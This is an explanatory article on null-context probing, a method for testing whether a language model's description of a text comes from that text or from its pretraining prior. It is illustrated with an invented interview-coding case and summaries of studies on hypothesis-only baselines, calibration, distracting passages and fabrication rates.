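# Null-context probing: testing whether a language model reports a feature from its pretraining or from the text it was given

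## What the test asks and the ideas it rests on

Null-context probing tests whether a language model's description of a text comes from that text. A tester gives the model a text that almost certainly lacks some feature, asks the model to describe that feature, and compares the answer with what the model writes about texts that do have it. The feature can be anything a reader might look for, such as a theme in an interview, a grammatical construction or a fact about a person. The tester needs only the model's inputs and outputs, not access to its inner workings.

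Suppose a research team has interviewed office workers and wants to know which of them fear losing work to AI. The team gives a model one of the transcripts and asks about that fear. The model answers that the participant shows "anxiety about being replaced, some resignation, and a wish to learn new skills". This may well be right, but it would fit almost any such interview, so someone who had never read the transcript could have written it.

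### What comes from pretraining and what comes from the text

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It learns facts this way, and also looser regularities, such as which worries people tend to mention when they talk about their jobs and how a social scientist would summarise them. The *pretraining prior* for a feature is what the model tends to write about that feature because of this training, regardless of the input. The model gets the rest from the input, which in the invented case is what this participant told this interviewer.

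Every answer draws on both the model's pretraining and the text it was given. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025), a position paper, describes this as "context-directed extrapolation from training data priors", which roughly means that the prompt guides how the model extends what it learned in training. This description is useful here even if it isn't a full account of language models. A model with no prior couldn't read English, let alone recognise a worried office worker, so the team can't object to an answer just because it relies on the prior. They should worry if the answer would have been the same with a different transcript in the prompt.

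A correct answer doesn't show whether the model recalled the feature from pretraining or inferred it from the text it was given, because both can produce the same answer. Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026) make this point in *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, which concerns models that infer a language's grammar from sample sentences. The model may have recalled the right answer, and quoting a sample sentence doesn't show that the answer came from it.

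*Context or Knowledge* (2026) studies whether models can distinguish answers they took from a document from answers they had stored. Asking a model for its source produces more output from the same model, which also has to be checked. One of the study's conditions suggests a more reliable method. It pairs a question about the capital of France with a document about the capital of Canada. If the model answers "Paris", the experimenter, who chose the document, knows the answer didn't come from it. Null-context probing applies the same reasoning to features that are harder to define than a country's capital.

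### Supported by the text, or merely true

A report is *supported by the text* if a reader could justify it from that text alone, whether or not it is true of the world. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) has a table of the four combinations of supported or unsupported and true or false. The table below uses the same layout with invented examples. In all four, the model reports that the participant is afraid of losing her work to AI.

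| | True of the participant | False of the participant |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the text** | She tells the interviewer that the company's new AI software keeps her awake because it could do her job, and it does keep her awake. | She tells the interviewer the same thing, but she is exaggerating and sleeps fine. |
| **Not supported by the text** | The interview is entirely about her tomatoes. She does fear for her job, and has told her sister so. | The interview is entirely about her tomatoes. She retired years ago and has no job to lose. |

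If the team checks the model by phoning the participants and asking whether they are afraid, the calls sort the reports by column. The model's report on the tomato interview passes because the gardener is secretly worried, even though the interview gave the model no evidence of it. Its report on the exaggerator fails, although the model read that interview correctly.

Checking reports against known facts can even rank models in the wrong order. Take another invented batch of 100 office workers, of whom 70 fear for their jobs but only 30 mention it in their interviews. A model that ignores the transcripts and reports the fear every time agrees with the phone calls in 70 cases. A model that reports the fear only where the transcript supports it agrees in 60: the 30 who mentioned it and the 30 who don't have it. The check therefore ranks the model that ignored the transcripts higher. Wang and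 Song found the same problem in an actual model. Of the labels it had drawn from its memory of famous names, 98.6% were true of the famous person, but the texts supported none of them.

A model that adds the fear from its prior can distort the team's results even if every addition is true, as when the worried gardener really is worried. Whether it does depends on what the team is measuring. If they want to know how often people mention the fear, or whether nurses mention it more than accountants, the additions inflate the count and blur the comparison.

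### The test in its simplest form

The team needs two kinds of text. A *relevant text* is one in which independent readers have found the feature. A *null text* doesn't contain the feature, or is very unlikely to. The team gives the model the same request with each text and collects its *reports*. A report is the model's whole answer, including whether it says the feature is present, how it describes the feature, and which examples it cites.

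The team then checks whether the reports from the null texts are similar to those from the relevant texts, and whether the cited examples appear in the text the model was given.

On a null text the model should abstain, that is, answer that the feature is absent or that the text doesn't settle the matter. If it claims to have found the feature, it has made a *false report*. In the invented case, suppose the model gets a transcript about gardening and again describes anxiety about replacement, mixed with resignation. It may support this with a made-up quotation ("I don't know how long they'll still need me"), or it may stretch the meaning of something the participant did say, about a robot mower that does the whole lawn by itself. The description is the same in both cases, but a text search would expose only the made-up quotation, so the team needs to check the content of the reports as well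 as the quotations.

A false report doesn't necessarily come from the prior, though. A request to describe a participant's fear presupposes that there is one, and a model may supply the kind of answer requested. This is *compliance*, which can occur even if the model has learned no particular association between interviews and AI.

### Where the design comes from

Researchers were testing what systems could do without the text well before anyone used chat models to code interviews. Much of the early work concerned natural language inference, a task in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. With no premise to infer from, the classifier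 should have done no better than a rule that always picks the most common label. It beat that rule on six of ten datasets. On the Stanford dataset SNLI, one of the largest, it got 69% right, compared with 34% for the rule.

The reason was largely how the datasets were made. For SNLI, crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that these workers tended to use negation and vague wording for particular labels. A simple text classifier could correctly label about 67% of SNLI from the hypothesis alone, and 53% of MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied sources.

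In the same year, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran a similar test on question-answering benchmarks in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* To keep the systems otherwise unchanged, they replaced the passage with a random one, or with gibberish that had the candidate answers scattered through it. In a separate condition, they kept the passage and randomised the question. On one of the twenty tasks in bAbI, a set of simple machine-generated stories, a system given only the question scored 91%, against 93% when it also had the passage. On a benchmark of sentences from children's books, the question alone gave better results than the question and passage together when the missing word was a verb (55.7% against 52.5%). On other benchmarks, systems did need the passage. On SQuAD, where the system has to pick out a stretch of the passage, the score fell from 79.1 to 4.0 without it,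 on a measure of word overlap that runs to 100. A system's failure to use the text can therefore be due to the task as much as the system, so a tester has to try each task separately.

These 2018 results are precursors of null-context probing more in method than in subject. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the hypothesis-only effect, which comes from quirks in the classifier's training dataset, from the bias of a large language model, which comes from pretraining. A model can therefore be biased in what it reports about the team's interviews without having been trained on them.

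In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) measured such expectations in GPT-3 with an input they called "content-free". They showed the model two labelled film reviews, one negative and one positive, and then the string "N/A" in place of a third review. An unbiased model would have split its probability evenly between the two labels, but GPT-3 gave 61.8% to "Positive". They wanted to use this measurement to correct the model's other answers, but it is also interesting in itself because it shows which label the model favours when there is no review to judge.

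An empty input isn't always neutral, however. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that in tasks comparing two texts, a model given "N/A" for both leans towards "entailment", possibly because the two inputs match. This is a reason to use real text that happens to lack the feature.

### The random-premise test

The closest earlier test does use real sentences. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) took pairs of short statements about the same two things and changed what the first statement, the premise, said about them. In one original pair, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The altered premise, "George Bush resided in Texas", is still a natural sentence about Bush and Texas, but it doesn't entail the conclusion. Because two randomly paired predicates rarely entail one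 another, the researchers relabelled every altered pair as "no entailment" and counted each "yes" from a model as a false positive.

Separately, they asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, to find out which hypotheses it would already assert. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were respectively 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to claim a false entailment when they already asserted the hypothesis as when they didn't. The LLaMA and PaLM models had only been pretrained, not tuned to follow instructions, which is good evidence that the effect starts in pretraining.

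Remembered statements explained only some of the false positives. When McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with placeholders such as "location X", the models produced fewer false positives overall, but still produced more when the premise used a rarer expression than the hypothesis. The rarer expression in English is often the more specific one (sprinting entails running), so frequency is a fair guide to entailment. The models followed it even when the two predicates were unrelated. A prior can therefore consist of general patterns of wording, which are harder to spot than a remembered fact about a particular person, such as George Bush.

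A weakness of the test is that a random premise sometimes entails the conclusion by accident. Of the altered pairs the researchers inspected, 86.6% were really non-entailing, 3.8% were undecided, and 9.6% were entailing, so "yes" was the right answer. These entailing pairs inflate the raw count of false positives, though they could explain a doubling only if they were heavily concentrated among the conclusions the models already asserted. The same problem could affect any null text built by chance or by rule.

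### What newer work on priors adds

The three models in that experiment are now very old, but later work suggests that better reading alone may not fix the problem, which is partly a failure to use information the model already has. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 puzzles with a single right answer. In one, the model had to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back one place in the alphabet. It listed the correct letters one by one, i-n-f-i-d-e-l, and then wrote "infield". When it had to count letters in a row, its answers bunched at multiples of ten. Tests on the model's internal states indicated that the information needed for the right answer was often there, but that the model's tendency to produce common outputs had overridden it. To measure that tendency,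 the researchers asked the model to guess the answer before they gave it any encoded text, which is about as bare a null context as possible. The study tested one small model on artificial puzzles, so it shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it happens in interview coding.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found a related failure in much more recent systems. They wrote short biographies that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which scientist the text described. When the two names were the only options, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. Models made many of the errors despite correctly answering separate questions about the relevant facts. Because error rates varied so widely, a result for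 one model is a poor guide to another.

Models also differ in the content of their priors. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports on sixteen models that received almost no instructions. The most common topics varied by model family. GPT-OSS mostly produced programming and mathematics, while Llama most often produced literary text. A team that switches models during a project should probably run its null texts again.

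### A design with several names

"Null-context probing" isn't a standard name, so a search for it will miss most of the relevant work. Other work uses content-free inputs or random premises. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) uses a "null-input prompt", which puts a deliberately meaningless input where the text would go. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) studies models that judge an answer by checking it for errors against a source document. In one control, the experimenters replaced the true source with a "placebo", a source of the same length from another item in the same task, and the judge kept flagging errors for which it had no evidence.

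The placebo study also found that irrelevant text lowered accuracy compared with no text. When models had to answer questions themselves, one that received another item's material reached an accuracy of 0.20, while two that received nothing reached 0.32 and 0.45. A tester therefore can't assume that a null text will give the same results as an empty prompt.

Null-context probing is hard to credit to a single inventor. McKenna and colleagues took inspiration from the hypothesis-only baseline used by Poliak and colleagues, who in turn pointed to earlier work on a story-completion task. In that work, a classifier identified the right ending by its writing style, without using the story.

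### The running example

Researchers do use models for work like that in the invented case. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model assigns codes to interview segments and then groups the codes into themes. The model produced fewer themes than the human analysts and put more codes in each. Broad themes aren't necessarily wrong, but a broader theme fits more transcripts, so its fit with any one transcript is less informative.

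Suppose the invented team collects 50 relevant transcripts, all from interviews with office workers in which independent readers have found the fear of losing work to AI. The team also collects 50 null transcripts from interviews about gardening. It doesn't rely on the topic to keep the fear out, given the one-in-ten accidents in the random-premise test. A gardener can easily mention a nephew whose firm has just replaced its copywriters with AI. Two coders therefore read all 50 gardening transcripts in full and confirm that nobody in them voices the fear. The model then receives all 100 transcripts, one at a time, with the same request.

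## Choosing a text that lacks the feature

Besides using the gardening transcripts as the null text, a tester could send the request with no text, or take a transcript in which someone voices the fear and delete those passages. The conclusions a tester can draw from the model's answer depend on how much the null text has in common with the relevant texts.

If the model reports the fear from a null text, it didn't need anything that the null text lacks. When the null text is an empty prompt, which contains only the request, the report can't be a misreading of anything. If the model instead abstains on the null text and reports the fear from the relevant ones, something that the null text lacks made the difference. With an empty prompt, this could be anything, including the mere presence of a transcript, so a distant null is informative mainly when the model fails. With an edited transcript,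 it is probably the deleted passages, which is why a close null is informative mainly when the model passes.

The table lists the kinds of null text roughly from most distant to closest. The last column gives the explanation the tester can reject if the model reliably abstains on the null text but reports the fear when given relevant transcripts.

| Null text | What it keeps | What it changes | Explanation that abstention rules out |
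|---|---|---|---|
| No text | The request | Everything else | The request alone produces the report |
| A placeholder such as "N/A" | The request, with something in the place of the text | The text's content, length and form | Any input at all produces the report |
| A relevant transcript with its words scrambled | Vocabulary and length | Word order, and with it the meaning | The vocabulary alone produces the report |
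| Natural text on another subject | Readable language, plus length, format and genre if the tester matches them | The subject and the feature | Any interview produces the report |
| Text on the same subject without the feature | The subject as well | The participant and the feature | Any interview about office work produces the report |
| A relevant transcript with the feature edited out | The participant and nearly every word | The passages that express the feature | Something else in this transcript produces the report |

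### Inputs that aren't real texts

An empty prompt takes no effort to make, and nobody has to check it for the feature. Its weakness is that the request refers to a transcript that isn't there. If the model replies that the transcript is missing, it has abstained, but only because there was no transcript.

Models don't always notice that the text lacks the feature. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) used puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle lists examples from an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new examples. When the researchers removed all the examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 rarely abstained and occasionally gave the right answer. Without examples to infer the rules from, they must have recalled or guessed those answers.

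A placeholder fills the space where the text should be, but it may also influence the model's answer, as the "N/A" inputs did when they pushed models towards "entailment". Both kinds of input are most useful as a quick first run. They give the team a sample of what the model writes about the fear when it has only the request to go on, which the team can later compare with the reports from real transcripts.

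Scrambling the words of a relevant transcript is more interesting, because "AI", "replace" and "job" are all still there. If the model still reports the fear, the vocabulary was enough. But scrambled text is so unlike ordinary input that the result may not carry over. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measures how far a model's next-word predictions lean on how common each word is in general. At the start of a coherent passage they lean on it heavily, and much less once the model has read a little further. With shuffled text, the small model Llama-3.2-1B went on leaning on word frequency throughout. Word frequency is a much cruder prior than an expectation about office workers, and a model of that size is a weak guide to current systems. Still, it's a reason to suspect that scrambled text exaggerates a model's reliance on its prior. (Enciphered text looks similar but serves a different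 purpose, and belongs with the follow-up tests.)

### Real text on a distant or a close subject

A real interview about gardening avoids these problems, but a model can reject it based on the subject alone, because the interview involves no employer or software. A model that reports the fear in every office worker it reads about, frightened or not, could still pass.

Research on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a document collection and gives the results to a model, offers some evidence on what makes a null text hard. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave models a question with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and told them to output a fixed "no response" marker in that case. Every passage was thus a null text for its question. They defined a passage's distracting effect as

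distracting effect = 1 − P(no response | question, passage),

so a passage that the model always rejects has an effect of 0, and one that always draws an answer has an effect of 1. A model might sometimes answer from memory instead, but this would affect all the passages for a question about equally, so the researchers used the measure only to compare passages for the same question.

Passages were more distracting the higher the search system ranked them. Adding a second ranking step, which makes search more accurate, made the top passages even more distracting. A passage that looks enough like an answer to be ranked highly by mistake also tends to mislead the model. Largely the same passages distracted all seven models, which had 3 to 70 billion parameters, although some models were more distractible than others.

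A shared subject wasn't enough to make a passage hard, though. When the researchers had a model write misleading passages, those that only discussed a related topic were the least distracting. Passages that tentatively gave a wrong answer were more distracting. For the question of which film has the song "On the Road Again", a passage about other Willie Nelson songs in films had a distracting effect of 0.34 on the model Falcon-3-3B. A passage that named *Smokey and the Bandit II* but called that answer a popular misconception had an effect of 1.00. For the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, the values were 0.00 and 0.04, so a hard null for one model may be easy for another.

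These were factual questions, and a theme in an interview may behave differently. But the result suggests how to pick a close null. An office worker who talks for an hour about spreadsheets is on the right subject, yet she may be nearly as easy to reject as the gardener. It would be harder to reject an office worker who says that AI doesn't worry her, or that she'd be scared if she were twenty-five, or that the man at the next desk is terrified. In each case the transcript contains almost everything a report of fear would need except the participant's own fear. (A tester can also match the names in the text, which matters when the feature is a fact about a known person.)

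Close nulls have a drawback too. If the model reports fear from the interview about spreadsheets, it may have relied on its prior, or it may have picked up a nervous remark that the team missed. A closer null is likely to contain more such remarks, so the test depends more on whether the team has established that the feature is absent.

### Editing the feature out

The closest null text is a relevant transcript with the feature removed. The participant and interviewer stay the same, so when the tester compares the model's reports on the two versions, any difference should come from the few paragraphs that changed.

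Most of Majmudar and Filatova's study concerns deletions of this kind. They looked through 53 puzzles for examples that the solver needed. They gave each example a Question Damage Score, which is the number of questions that need a word found in no other example. In a puzzle on Pali, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need it, so deleting that example damages two questions. They made two versions of each puzzle, one without the highest-scoring example and one without an example chosen at random. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example had a score above zero.

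The models were told to use only the examples and to answer "N/A" if these weren't sufficient. Across the 106 edited puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained on 2, Gemini on 6 and Claude on 30. Excluding puzzles where the model had also abstained on the original version, the counts are 0, 2 and 21. Claude's 21 abstentions included 10 after random deletions and 11 after targeted ones, so they didn't depend on whether the missing example mattered. These counts are a rough measure, because the study counts abstentions by puzzle, while a deletion usually damages only a minority of a puzzle's questions. A model was right to answer the undamaged ones.

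Majmudar and Filatova also used the models as judges, showing them the original puzzle, the answer key and the edited version. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90. Olympiad puzzles are published, so the model may have recalled some answers. But Gemini attempted each version only once, so a few of the gains may be luck. Fourteen of the 21 cases were ties, and in those the model may have got the damaged question wrong both times. *Sufficient Context* (2024) had already found that models gave many correct answers when the material they were given was insufficient to support them.

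It's also hard to be sure that a deletion has removed the information. A word that appears only once may share its stem with a word elsewhere in the puzzle, and a good solver can use that word to recover what was deleted. The judges disagreed on this. Of the 46 puzzles that the score classed as damaged, Gemini rated 33 unsolvable, Claude 28 and GPT-5.4 23.

Deleting a passage from an interview can also leave signs of the feature elsewhere. Suppose the team deletes the paragraph in which a participant says that AI keeps her awake. Later in the transcript, the interviewer still says, "You mentioned you were worried," and the participant explains that she is taking an evening course "just to be safe". If the model reports fear, the remaining text supports that report. Someone who hasn't seen the original should therefore read the whole edited version before the team uses it.

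Cutting also leaves a join, which may itself affect the model. *The Direction of Ignorance* reports that a model's reliance on word frequency jumped where two unrelated passages were spliced together. A cut within one interview should be less abrupt, but the team can control for it with a third version of the transcript that has a neutral passage of the same length removed. If the model still reports the fear from that version and abstains on the one without the fear, the cut alone can't explain the difference.

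### Establishing that the feature is absent

The safest method is to construct the text so that it can't contain the feature. For *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) filled a database with invented entities and facts and used templates to generate documents from it. Some of the questions were about entities that appear nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer is a fabrication, and nobody has to read the documents to establish this. Roig generated the documents without a language model, which might have added details that models tend to predict.

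Constructing a text that lacks the feature works well when the feature is a fact, but badly when it is a theme. A program can guarantee that a company isn't in a set of contracts, but not that an invented interviewee never sounds anxious about what AI means for her job. Automated checks have a similar limit. Amiraz and colleagues discarded any passage that contained the known answer or that a separate model classified as implying it, but a theme has no known answer to check for. Searching for "AI" and "job" would find some expressions of the interviewee's anxiety but miss "they'll manage fine without me soon".

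To check that a text lacks a theme, someone has to read it, preferably without knowing that it is supposed to be null. If the theme is a particular fear, for example, two coders given a folder labelled "gardening, no fear" will probably find none. It is better to mix the candidate null texts with relevant ones, remove titles and file names, and ask the coders to mark every passage in which a participant voices the fear. The relevant texts also show whether the coders are paying attention. The coders need a written definition of the fear beforehand, since they'll otherwise disagree about borderline passages.

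Human readers have priors as well. Majmudar and Filatova decided against using language experts to judge their edited puzzles, partly because an expert who already knows the grammar can't easily tell whether the remaining examples reveal it. Similarly, a coder who has spent a month reading transcripts of frightened office workers may find it hard to tell whether a merely gloomy transcript shows fear. The cautious rule is to drop a text if either coder finds the feature in it, but this removes the doubtful transcripts, which would have been the hardest nulls.

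If there is too much text to read, the team can read a random sample, but a clean sample proves less than one might expect. Let *p* be the share of passages in the whole collection that contain the feature. The chance that *n* randomly chosen passages are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

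For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the *rule of three*. If the team reads 60 passages and finds no fear in any of them, the upper bound is 3/60, or 5% (the exact figure is 4.9%). Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 clean passages.

Even if at most 5% of passages contain the fear, a large share of transcripts can contain it. If each transcript has 20 passages, and each passage independently has a 5% chance of containing the fear, then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of transcripts contain it at least once. Since the model receives whole transcripts, the team should sample whole transcripts and apply the rule to those.

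The rule also assumes that the sample is random and that the coders miss nothing. Sixty passages from three interviews are much weaker evidence than sixty from sixty interviews, because a participant who isn't worried in one passage probably isn't worried in the next. And if the coders catch only 80% of instances, the bound rises to 3/(60 × 0.8), or about 6%. Reading all the text removes the sampling error, but coders can still miss instances.

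### Irrelevant text still affects the answer

Two papers from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics show that irrelevant text also changes a model's answer, so a text without the feature may not leave the model with its prior.

In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) put an unrelated statement before a factual question. Llama-3 answered "French" when given only "The original language of *A Secret* was", but "Japanese" when "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" came first. The researchers used 39 types of fact, such as a film's language or a company's founding place, and combined about 27,600 questions with some 3,900 statements each to make 106 million pairs.

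Accuracy fell only slightly, from 47.2% to 43.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 and from 38.2% to 35.3% for Mistral. But a tester who looks only at accuracy can miss a large effect, because the irrelevant statement changed 38.3% of Llama-3's answers and 48.0% of Mistral's, and many of these changes replaced one wrong answer with another. This may partly explain why some earlier work, which Amiraz and colleagues cite, found that random passages don't harm answer quality.

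Cheng and colleagues propose that the model forms the new answers by combining the type of answer from the question (a language) with a detail from the statement (Japan). They checked 500 candidate answers that had entered the model's top three only after the statement was added, and 71.0% had both the right type and an identifiable detail from the statement. The pattern was about as common in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 as in the smaller one. All the models had only been pretrained, so a current chat model may be less affected by the statement.

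In the invented case, the request would supply the type (a fear about losing work), and the gardening transcript would supply details such as the robot mower. The report would differ on the surface from reports on office workers, even if the fear came from the prior.

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found a simpler effect, which they call *contextual entrainment*. A model becomes more likely to produce any word that has already appeared in its input. For example, they asked what colour mangoes are on the inside, after first giving the model a related sentence (bananas are white inside), an irrelevant one (the capital of Canada is Ottawa) or a single random word ("Promotion"). Each addition raised the probability of the word it introduced. These words normally had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the added text could multiply it by 10 to 100.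 False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

The result held for all five models the researchers tested, from GPT-2 XL to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, none of which is large or recent. For questions about capital cities, they also traced it to 36 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one word to another. Switching those heads off lowered the intruding word's average rank among the model's predictions from about 38th to about 1,290th.

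Most of these probabilities remain small even when multiplied by 100, and Niu and colleagues measured single words, not whole reports. But a report is long, so a stray word could enter at many points. Gardeners talk about replacing soil and being afraid of frost, so a gardening transcript contains some of the same words as the report the team is testing for.

No null text is neutral, and a tester who uses just one can't separate its influence from the model's general tendencies. Testers should therefore use several null texts on unrelated subjects, such as interviews about gardening, choirs, moving house and amateur football. If the model reports a fear of losing work at a similar rate in all of them, the cause is probably the request or the model's prior, which are the same in each test. If it reports that fear only in the gardening interviews, the team should check them for possible triggers,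 such as mentions of mowers.

### Length, format and genre

A null text that is much longer or shorter than the relevant texts differs from them in length as well as in lacking the feature. Roig's study, the largest on this question, tested 35 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on about 172 billion tokens, which are words and word fragments. It compared inputs of 32,000 tokens (about 24,000 English words), 128,000 tokens and 200,000 tokens. Roig measured fabrication by asking about entities that weren't in the documents and about details that particular documents left out.

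The lowest fabrication rate for any model was 1.19% at 32,000 tokens, 3.19% at 128,000 and 10.25% at 200,000. The trend in these figures is misleading because only 26 of the models could handle 128,000 tokens and only 11 could handle 200,000. GLM 4.5, which had the lowest rate at the two shorter lengths, isn't among those 11. Comparing each model with itself across lengths is safer. The table gives examples, using each model's lowest rate at each length, in per cent.

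| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19 | 3.19 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27 | 10.42 | 46.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98 | 32.15 | – |

Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the fabrication rate rose in 19 of 26 models and fell in seven. All 11 models that could take 200,000 tokens fabricated more at that length than at 32,000, though for one of them the difference was under a percentage point. Fabrication usually increases with length, but the increase varies too much between models for a tester to correct for length with a standard factor. A single model's rate can also fall and then rise as the text gets longer. In Roig's earlier paper, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), Qwen3 Next fabricated 40.9% of the time at the shortest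 length, 9.6% at the middle one and 15.2% at the longest.

An hour of conversation is perhaps 9,000 words, well below even the shortest of these inputs, so the team can't tell from Roig's figures how a model's answers change between a twenty-minute and a sixty-minute interview. The figures matter more if the team pastes fifty transcripts into one prompt. In any case, the team can easily match lengths by pairing each relevant transcript with a null transcript of about the same length. This is better than cutting or padding, because cutting can remove the feature from a relevant text and padding adds material that nobody has checked.

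The null texts should also match the relevant transcripts in format and genre. If the transcripts have timestamps and speaker labels and the null texts are magazine articles, the model may abstain because an article has no participant. A header that reads "Project: AI and job insecurity" may be enough to make the model report the fear, so it should be removed from both sets. Genre also affects which prior the test measures. Models have presumably seen many interviews followed by a researcher's summary of the participant's worries, and a gardening interview is more likely to prompt such a summary than a seed catalogue is.

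### The gardening interviews

The invented team chooses 50 gardening interviews because two coders can read them all and should seldom disagree, since people talking about gardening rarely express a fear of losing work to AI. The team picks interviews that match the office workers' in length, uses the same speaker labels and strips the headers.

The gardening interviews are still a distant null. If the model describes a fear of losing work in them, the team has a serious problem, because almost nothing in the text suggests it. If the model abstains on all 50, it may have done so only because the subject is gardening. To find out, the team would need interviews with office workers who aren't afraid, and two coders to work out what counts as fear. Because all 50 transcripts share a subject, using many of them averages out the quirks of individual gardeners but not the influence of gardening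 itself.

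## Wording the request

A request to describe a participant's fear contains a *presupposition*, something a sentence takes for granted instead of asserting. Presuppositions usually survive negation, so "don't describe her fear" still implies that she has one. A model that receives the original request with a gardening transcript can only answer correctly by rejecting the presupposition, but developers train chat models to do what users ask.

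Models differ in how they handle a false presupposition. In an early example, Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas (*Null-Shot Prompting*, 2024) told models to use the examples in the "Examples" section of a prompt that had no such section. This made some models more accurate. On algebra problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose by 34% relative to the plain prompt. On a task with two possible answers, Claude 3 Opus's accuracy fell by 99%. Guessing would have got about half right, so the model probably chose neither answer, perhaps because it pointed out that the examples were missing. If so, the scoring treated a sensible reply as an error. These models are now very old, and the technique is mainly of historical interest.

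### Four ways to ask

The invented team could ask about the fear in any of these ways.

| Request | What it takes for granted | What it measures on a null text |
|---|---|---|
| "Describe the participant's fear of losing work to AI." | The participant has the fear | What the model writes about the fear when it has no evidence |
| "Find three examples of the participant's fear of losing work to AI." | The participant has the fear and voices it at least three times | What the model will stretch or make up to serve as evidence |
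| "Does the participant express a fear of losing work to AI?" | Only that the transcript settles the question | How often the model claims to find the fear |
| "Does the participant express a fear of losing work to AI, or can this not be determined from the transcript?" | Nothing about the fear | How often the model claims to find the fear when it could easily abstain |

Asking the model to describe the participant's fear produces the most text, so it gives the team the best sample of the model's prior. But it is a poor measure of whether the model can tell a frightened participant from a calm one, because even a model that can tell them apart may describe a calm participant as afraid when asked to describe fear.

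Asking for three examples produces quotations that the team can check, but it can also cause errors on relevant texts. If an office worker voices the fear only twice, the model may make up a third quotation to meet the request. The team can then infer little about how the model would have behaved if asked for "any examples".

A yes/no question gives a rate that is easy to compare across texts, but a "yes" about a gardening transcript doesn't show what the model counted as the feature. The team can ask for a supporting passage in the same request, as long as it adds "if there is one". That phrase lets the model answer that there is no such passage, so a false report is harder to blame on the request.

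The verb also matters. If the team asks whether the gardener *expresses* the fear, the right answer is "no", but the transcript doesn't settle whether she *is afraid*, since she may have told only her sister. A team that wants to know what the transcripts support should ask about expression.

The team has to use exactly the same wording for the gardeners and the office workers, because otherwise a difference between the reports could come from the request. Even calling one group "participants" and the other "employees" could cause a difference. The team should also put each request in a new conversation, because a model that has just described someone's fear is likely to say "yes" if it is then asked whether the fear is there.

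### Asking for "the regularity"

An experiment with numbers shows how much the wording can matter. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, gave models the first five numbers of a series and asked them to "explain the regularity" in one sentence. (The title is Francis Bacon's name for the human tendency to suppose more order in the world than there is.) Of the 724 series, 262 followed a simple rule, such as adding eight each time, 262 followed such a rule except for one number that was off by one, and 200 were random. In half of the random series, each number was larger than the last.

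The five models dated from 2024 and 2025. An answer counted as a success if it described a rule consistent with the numbers, or if it said "random" for a series without a clean rule. All five models succeeded every time on arithmetic series, but their average success rate on unrestricted random series was 26.8%.

Ishikawa and colleagues then repeated the experiment, adding a sentence that allowed the models to call a series random if they found "no significant regularity". The table gives the success rates on random series in per cent.

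| Model | Random, original request | Random, "random" allowed | Random but increasing, original request | Random but increasing, "random" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8 | 83 | 7 | 46 |
| o3 | 52 | 94 | 66 | 85 |
| o4-mini | 43 | 97 | 56 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 30 | 44 | 40 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0 | 86 | 4 | 20 |
| Average | 26.8 | 78.0 | 35.4 | 56.4 |

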